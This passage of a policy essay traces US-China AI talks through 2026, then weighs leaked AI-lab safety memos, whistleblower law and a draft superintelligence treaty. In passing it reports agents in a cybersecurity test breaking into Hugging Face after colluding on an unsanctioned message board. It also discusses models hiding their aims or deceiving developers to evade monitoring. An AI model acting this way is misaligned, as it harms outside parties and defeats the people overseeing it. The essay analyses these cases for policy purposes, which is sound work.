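By mid-May, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, according to Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. These flaws are better evidence of what the models can do than a leaked draft or a press release, because programmers can check whether a reported flaw is real, and a government that distrusts American companies can test its own software.

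The leak came twelve days before an announcement that was coming anyway. Without the leak, Mythos would still have found the same flaws and alarmed the same bankers. The leak may have brought the announcement forward or drawn more attention to it, but no public evidence shows that either effect mattered to diplomats.

### The failed talks of 2024

American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI risks before Mythos existed. Xi met President Biden at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and the *Los Angeles Times* reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency channel for AI. The two presidents authorised talks, which opened in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, but according to Singer, the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced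 chips. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated worries about runaway AI as academic.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a technology as "a trap". They had some reason to, because Washington was already limiting China's access to chips and could have used a warning about the dangers of AI as an excuse to limit it further. Fearon's theory predicts this kind of distrust.

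Even so, in November 2024 the two countries agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. No leak preceded that agreement. Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that the team did not seem particularly interested.

### Why Washington reopened the subject

In May 2026, officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that American and Chinese representatives had quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel. They said shared alarm over the debut of Mythos had prompted these contacts. A few days before the summit, another senior official told reporters that the White House wanted to set up a channel but had not decided how formal it would be.

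This is the best evidence that an AI development changed diplomacy in 2026. It comes partly from officials who were presumably involved, though they spoke anonymously and would have liked the administration to look responsive. Sullivan also thought the administration's attitude had changed within weeks, but his opinion adds less because he was no longer in government and the change vindicated his own policy.

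The new attitude had limits. After Silicon Valley objected to the idea of government reviews, the White House assured companies that submitting their models would be voluntary. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance.

China's reasons are harder to establish. Sullivan thought its leaders now felt more urgency. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". But the heads of leading Chinese laboratories were complaining about their shortage of computing power before Mythos appeared. Chinese researchers had also begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Singer mentions that Shanghai AI Lab had developed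 its own tests for such risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark considered the results similar to his company's.

The earlier worked example shows why despair might make China readier to talk. The rival began with a 0.4 chance of winning and a 5% risk of catastrophe, so racing was worth 28 to it and an agreement 25. If it learns only that it is further behind, and lowers its estimate of its chance of winning to 0.3, racing is worth 18.5 and it prefers the agreement, even though it thinks AI is no more dangerous than before. But the same news raises the leader's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7 and the value of racing from 47 to 56.5, which makes the leader less willing to stop. On these invented figures, a breakthrough makes only the weaker side more willing to talk, unless the leader also becomes frightened of what it has built. The bankers' meeting with Bessent may have had roughly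 that effect, though his main worry seems to have been hackers rather than loss of control.

### Beijing in May

Mythos probably moved AI up the summit's existing agenda, but the summit was not arranged to discuss Mythos. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina, describes months of expectations before the visit, including expectations about AI safety.

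On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Four months later, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything on AI in Beijing, and that the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped.

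The two countries' trade negotiators were mainly responsible for arranging the dialogue. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was practical because the trade teams already met regularly, but it was also likely to tilt the talks towards export controls. That would have revived the disagreement that spoiled the Geneva talks, though the trade negotiators might have been better able to bargain over it.

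### The summer break-ins

In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The incident came closer than the Mythos draft to the danger in *AI 2027*, because the agents had done something their developers did not intend.

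The leak can't have caused the decision to talk, which dates from May, and the idea of an emergency channel is older still. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report of 21 July that the two governments planned to meet in September.

The break-in may have made that idea seem more practical. In September Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council about the attack, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for companies and governments to share incident reports quickly. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that when Delangue's team tried to use closed American models to defend itself, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead, which is awkward for Washington. Beijing could conclude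 that open models are valuable as easily as it could conclude that a hotline is needed.

No public account from either government credits the break-in with the channel. It is a plausible extra reason for something they were already considering.

### A dialogue and a channel

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Their teams discussed AI during economic and trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first dialogue on AI.

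In public, Trump was much less cooperative. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added that his guardrail was the Department of Justice. A few hours later, Xi said beside him at the White House that governments should keep AI "always under human control".

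Their governments nevertheless published similar accounts of an agreement at the end of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed on the term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI". The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to be careful when only one government describes what both have agreed.

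Neither text defines an incident or specifies what information a government has to send. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, Washington would have to decide whether to admit it, and Beijing whether to believe it was an accident. A phone line helps only if both governments have thought about these decisions beforehand. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit fell short of major breakthroughs, but analysts it cited thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

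### Whether the dialogue has met

The September texts refer to the "next exchange", so both governments apparently count the New York meeting as the first. It is less clear when the new body will hold its first meeting. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a Chinese news item.

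In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the November talks were still pending, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). By early December neither government seems to have announced a separate November round. They may have met privately, or they may be counting the leaders' conversation as that round.

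### What the "minimum guardrails" contain

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He also said "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). So there is no published description of the guardrails.

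Bessent was more specific the next day. In a CNBC interview, reported by Reuters and carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both leaders agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military operations and that a human should always take part in such decisions. This goes further than the Peru agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It isn't clear whether an officer who approves a list of targets chosen by a machine counts as taking part in the decision, or how Washington would find out if China's army had stopped requiring that approval.

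The meetings since 2024 have produced these results on AI:

| Meeting | Result | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No meaningful progress | Which risks to discuss |
| Peru, November 2024 | Keep AI out of nuclear command and control | How to verify it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A promise of government talks | Dates and subjects |
| New York, September 2026 | First exchange under Trump | Terms for reporting incidents |
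| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions; "minimum guardrails" | Definitions and enforcement |

The list shows steady movement, but a government could keep every promise on it without delaying any model.

### Trade, chips and China's wish for global rules

Both governments had other reasons to talk. They were recovering from the trade war of 2025 and needed to preserve a truce. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that they extended it in September by only two months. They put off the main questions about tariffs, rare earths and technology. Their leaders were meeting so often that they needed something to announce at each summit, and an undefined channel was easier to agree on than chip exports. Trade can explain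 why the summits happened and why the same officials handled AI, but it explains less well why the Trump administration took up an emergency channel in the spring of 2026 after more than a year of little interest.

Beijing also had its own motive to attend, because it wanted chips. Looser export controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and he couldn't make that request at an AI meeting without agreeing to attend. Singer thinks the United States should reject any exchange of chips for safety promises, as it did in 2024. But the wish for chips can't explain the change, because China wanted the same thing in Geneva and those talks failed.

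China's aims in the chip trade have become harder to judge. Bessent said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, and that few Chinese orders were arriving. He thought China was trying to build its own supply. If he is right, Beijing may want the restrictions on better chips lifted, or it may object to them in principle while relying less on American chips.

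China had also called for international AI rules well before Mythos. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. After the September summit, the Chinese foreign ministry repeated that the United Nations should have the central role but said it would keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). These positions make it easy for Beijing to accept a dialogue, and they also serve its interests, since many members of the new organisation want access to the technology that American controls restrict.

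Each side has an account in which the other sought the talks. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) said Washington wanted them because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, especially after Beijing's new partnerships. Some Americans expected China to plead weakness to win concessions. Both accounts suit the people who give them. The officials' remarks in May suggest that the American attitude changed more, if only because China had never formally ruled out talks.

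### Evidence against a real change of course

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A spying scandal involving the former head of Nvidia had already added to the tension. The same day, Mao Ning objected to closed, exclusive "small circles" in AI when asked about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, according to a Chinese report, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

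BigGo Finance reported that on the day Trump endorsed minimum guardrails, he also said he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The dialogue may still have substance. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms treaties while building new missiles, and Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Xi went ahead with the meeting despite the new restrictions, which suggests that Beijing saw some value in the relationship beyond chips. But the talks have not slowed the race, since the restrictions were an attempt by Washington to widen its lead in the same week that it agreed to guardrails.

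Trump's position may have shifted slightly. In September he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and in November he thought some minimum was good. Without a definition of that minimum, it is hard to tell whether his policy changed or only his wording.

### How much the leak contributed

The draft was new to the public and probably to Beijing. It was less new to Washington, though it is unclear whether Anthropic warned officials before or after the files came out. Either way, the American government would have heard about the model from a better source within two weeks.

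Officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that the May contacts were connected to Mythos's debut. On present evidence, whatever influence Mythos had on the decision to talk came mainly from the model's abilities, then from Anthropic's own warnings, and much less from the leak. Neither government has released its internal papers, which may eventually show that somebody did act on the leak. The break-ins came after the decision to talk, so they can at most have influenced the incident channel.

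At about the same time, the trade truce produced a series of summits, other companies' models became dangerous too, and Chinese scientists were paying more attention to extreme risks. Some sort of dialogue might well have started in 2026 without Mythos, though probably later and with less interest from the US Treasury.

Private contacts began within weeks of the model's debut, and talks within months. The two governments have published matching promises, but they have signed no treaty and set no limits on AI development. This outcome dates only from May. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

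## How a leaked AI laboratory memo differs from a weapons defector's evidence

The Mythos files were a publicity draft that a company exposed by accident, so they are a poor guide to how a rival government would treat a memo that a worried employee leaked on purpose. Evidence from weapons defectors is a closer comparison, but a safety memo would differ from it in several ways, most of which would make the memo weaker evidence.

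### No promise to break

Weapons defectors usually reveal that a state has broken a promise. Vladimir Pasechnik showed that the Soviet Union was violating the BWC. Norway could ask for its heavy water back because Israel had signed a contract. No treaty yet limits the most advanced AI models, so a leaked memo revealing that an American company could no longer trust its own system would not show that Washington had broken a promise to Beijing. Nor would any international body have to take up the case the way the IAEA's board took up Iran's.

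Evidence may not need to show a breach to prompt action. Oleg Gordievsky reported Soviet fear, which was not a breach, and Britain still pressed Washington to act on it. But Britain was an ally asking for a modest precaution, and no agreement followed. A leaked AI memo might also prove a breach of domestic law, since California now bars large AI developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risks. That proof would help California's attorney general more than China, which could use the memo to embarrass Washington but would have no claim under California's law.

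### A danger to both sides

Soviet anthrax threatened people in the West, but a misaligned AI system would endanger its own makers too. Both governments therefore have something to fear, which gives a rival a reason to talk. The starkest version of this argument is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so no country could safely stand aside.

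A rival might respond to a leaked memo by waiting instead of negotiating. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If Beijing thought the memo would make Washington pause anyway, it could wait for that to happen without offering anything in return.

Waiting makes sense for a rival only if the failure stays small. A memo about an unreliable product would probably encourage the rival to wait while the developer faced lawsuits. Signs that a system was hiding its aims from its developers ought to worry the rival more, especially if the rival trains its own models in much the same way.

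### Results that outsiders can't repeat

A satellite can photograph a weapons site that a defector describes, but a leaked safety memo reports test results that specialists may dispute. Outsiders may be unable to repeat the tests without the model. In *AI 2027*, even people inside the company call the evidence inconclusive.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate, since neither the satellite pictures of Natanz nor the dented door in a Soviet test chamber proved what the buildings were for. AI evidence could be better in one respect, because a model is a set of files that can be copied exactly. An outside laboratory could run the same test on the same system, whereas nobody can rerun the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

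A leaked AI memo is hard for a foreign government to check because the company will not hand over its most valuable files and could retrain a suspect model before any inspector arrived. Evidence is easier to check when the harm reaches someone outside the company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, Hugging Face could give its own account of the attack.

### Know-how, traps and sincerity

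A memo explaining why a model is untrustworthy may have to describe how the company trained it, which could help a rival catch up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of what it was. By the same estimate, a single idea, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. One paragraph about a training method could therefore matter more to a rival than all the warnings around it, and could make the rival race harder, as in the earlier example with invented figures.

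The leaker can cut the technical passages, but that makes the memo harder to check. Carnegie and Carson describe the same dilemma for governments with secret intelligence.

The rival may also suspect that the memo is a trap meant to slow it down. Or it may suspect a marketing exercise, which was a reasonable way to read the Mythos draft. A leaker who risks a large loss is more convincing. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage. Curveball, by contrast, had something to gain from talking. Still, taking such a risk shows only that the leaker is sincere. Sincere employees can misread a test, and a suspicious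 government might wonder whether managers had let one of them find a misleading document.

### How to authenticate a memo

The routine detail that once made leaked papers convincing is now much weaker evidence that they are authentic, because a language model can produce a plausible safety memo in minutes, with charts, jargon and the names of real researchers.

An email is easier to authenticate than a standalone document. Many mail servers add a digital signature, known as DKIM, to outgoing messages. The server calculates a short code, called a hash, from the text and attachments, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key the company publishes, and the check fails if even one word has changed. A valid signature is strong evidence that the company's server sent exactly that message, unless someone stole the key. It can't show that the message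 is true, and an email that never left the company may have no signature.

A leaker can also prove that a document existed by a certain date. He publishes the file's hash, which reveals nothing about its contents, and releases the file later. If the memo warned of an accident that then happened, nobody could plausibly say that he wrote it afterwards.

Next, investigators can test the contents, as the *Sunday Times* did with Mordechai Vanunu's figures. A newspaper with an AI memo could separately ask a second employee about details it had not published. If the memo described odd behaviour in a model already on sale, outsiders could try to reproduce it.

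The owner's reaction can also help show whether a leak is real. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing Mythos, and Russia's arrest of Vil Mirzayanov suggested that his secrets were real. But a careful forger could add one false but important page to twenty real ones, and a company might then confirm the leak in general while disputing that page.

Checking a leaked memo can endanger its source. A company can give each reader a copy with slightly different wording, so a newspaper that prints the exact text may expose the leaker. A trusted body like Carnegie and Carson's "bank vault" could examine the original in private, but no international organisation yet does this for AI. A rival with spies inside the company might not need such a body because it could check the memo through them, though it would have good reason to keep the result secret.

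### What the law lets insiders tell, and to whom

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Most American whistleblower laws would not have helped them. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the federal law that covers warnings of danger protects only government employees, while private-sector laws generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

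The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would change this by protecting employees and contractors who report lawbreaking or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, and workers could not sign these rights away in a contract.

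Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in its first committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Also in June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had approved their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The whistleblower protections do not appear to have become law by early December.

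California's whistleblower protections, part of a law called SB 53, are already in force. They are narrower than some supporters wanted because legislators made late amendments that limited who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office runs a reporting tool, and since 2 August 2026 the general Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

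| | Federal bill | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed | In force | In force |
| Who may report | Employees and contractors, past and present | Any employee on lawbreaking; only some safety staff on catastrophic risk | People who work for or with AI providers |
| What they may report | Lawbreaking or a serious danger | Lawbreaking or a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act |
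| To whom | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Company channels, national authorities, the AI Office |
| The press | Not named | Not explicitly protected | Protected in limited circumstances |

California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that an employee can hardly calculate this for a new kind of risk, and that New York protects warnings about serious harm to even one person. The California law also leaves out contractors, who often do safety testing. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a large developer, though the employee can also sue.

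The safety team in *AI 2027* could probably use the California law. Its members would need only reasonable cause to believe that the system might escape its developer's control and do damage on that scale. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, a real model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count as a "critical safety incident" if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The company must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, and any employee may tell the attorney general if it doesn't. But LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the danger involves no violation of the law. A team member who took the memo to the *New York Times*, as somebody does in the scenario, would have no explicit protection.

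Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch, and the company says the two were unrelated. California law helps employees somewhat. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway, according to the text on FindLaw.

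European law gives more protection to people who go public. The Directive covers them if the authorities have failed to act on a report, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger. The AI Office's tool is also open to people "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose AI models, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. An engineer in San Francisco could therefore send a report to Brussels, a foreign authority, but it is doubtful that Brussels could protect him from an American employer. Karl Koch, who founded an organisation for AI whistleblowers, notes that American regulators likewise accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

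None of these laws names a foreign government as a protected recipient. The federal bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying an American one, but it protects only lawful acts, and courts would be unlikely to apply the phrase to a Chinese ministry. An employee who sent technical files to Beijing could break American export controls. If he meant to benefit a foreign government and the files contained trade secrets, he could also be guilty of economic espionage. Legally, an AI researcher who warned China the way Chang Hsien-yi warned the CIA would be much closer to a spy than to a whistleblower.

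A law-abiding insider's warning would reach Beijing only if American officials passed it on or made it public, and they might do neither. Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's evidence from the public for years, and an American government that wanted to stay ahead of China could do the same with a safety warning. Suppressing a warning completely would be harder because members of Congress can receive reports under the federal bill and could hold a hearing. Better protection for whistleblowers might still reduce public leaks, if employees who would have gone to a newspaper took a safer route.

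### Whistleblowers and interviews in a proposed treaty

MIRI's draft would give informants a much larger role, though mostly after governments had reached an agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, monitor smaller ones and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors can look for data centres full of chips, but forbidden research is harder to find because it may need only a few people and some ordinary computers.

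Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would therefore interview people who had worked on restricted subjects or were working on closely related ones, and would monitor where they were employed. Auditors from both countries would work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are so few important researchers. They estimate that the leading companies had about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and that the group critical to the most advanced work probably numbered in the hundreds.

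The treaty would legally protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, and any family members at risk. Confidentiality agreements could not stop such a report, retaliation would violate the treaty, and members would offer asylum and safe travel. The IAEA's safeguards contain no such protection for informants. A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours.

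A secret project is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. If it has n insiders and each independently has a probability p of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, an invented figure, the chance would be 87% with 200 insiders and 26% with 30.

The Soviet record suggests that such calculations are too optimistic. Biopreparat employed thousands of people but operated for about 16 years before Pasechnik defected. Its employees kept quiet because they were afraid, believed in the work or did not know its purpose. Interviews with AI researchers would run into the same problem. The draft also lets a researcher's own government supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct, which would make frank answers less likely. As AI systems do more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people who might talk.

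The draft treaty has weaknesses of its own. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. The draft also promises to protect informants' identities, yet it requires the treaty's technical body to pass all compliance information unfiltered to Washington and Beijing. A Chinese engineer who reported a hidden Chinese data centre would have to trust that Beijing couldn't work out who had written the report.

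Paying informants might bring in more reports, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could see it as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". A false report could also be very dangerous, because the draft allows members to sabotage or bomb a suspected project as a last resort if they have "credible evidence" that it is building superintelligence. The Executive Council would review whether an attack was justified, but the draft does not require its approval beforehand.
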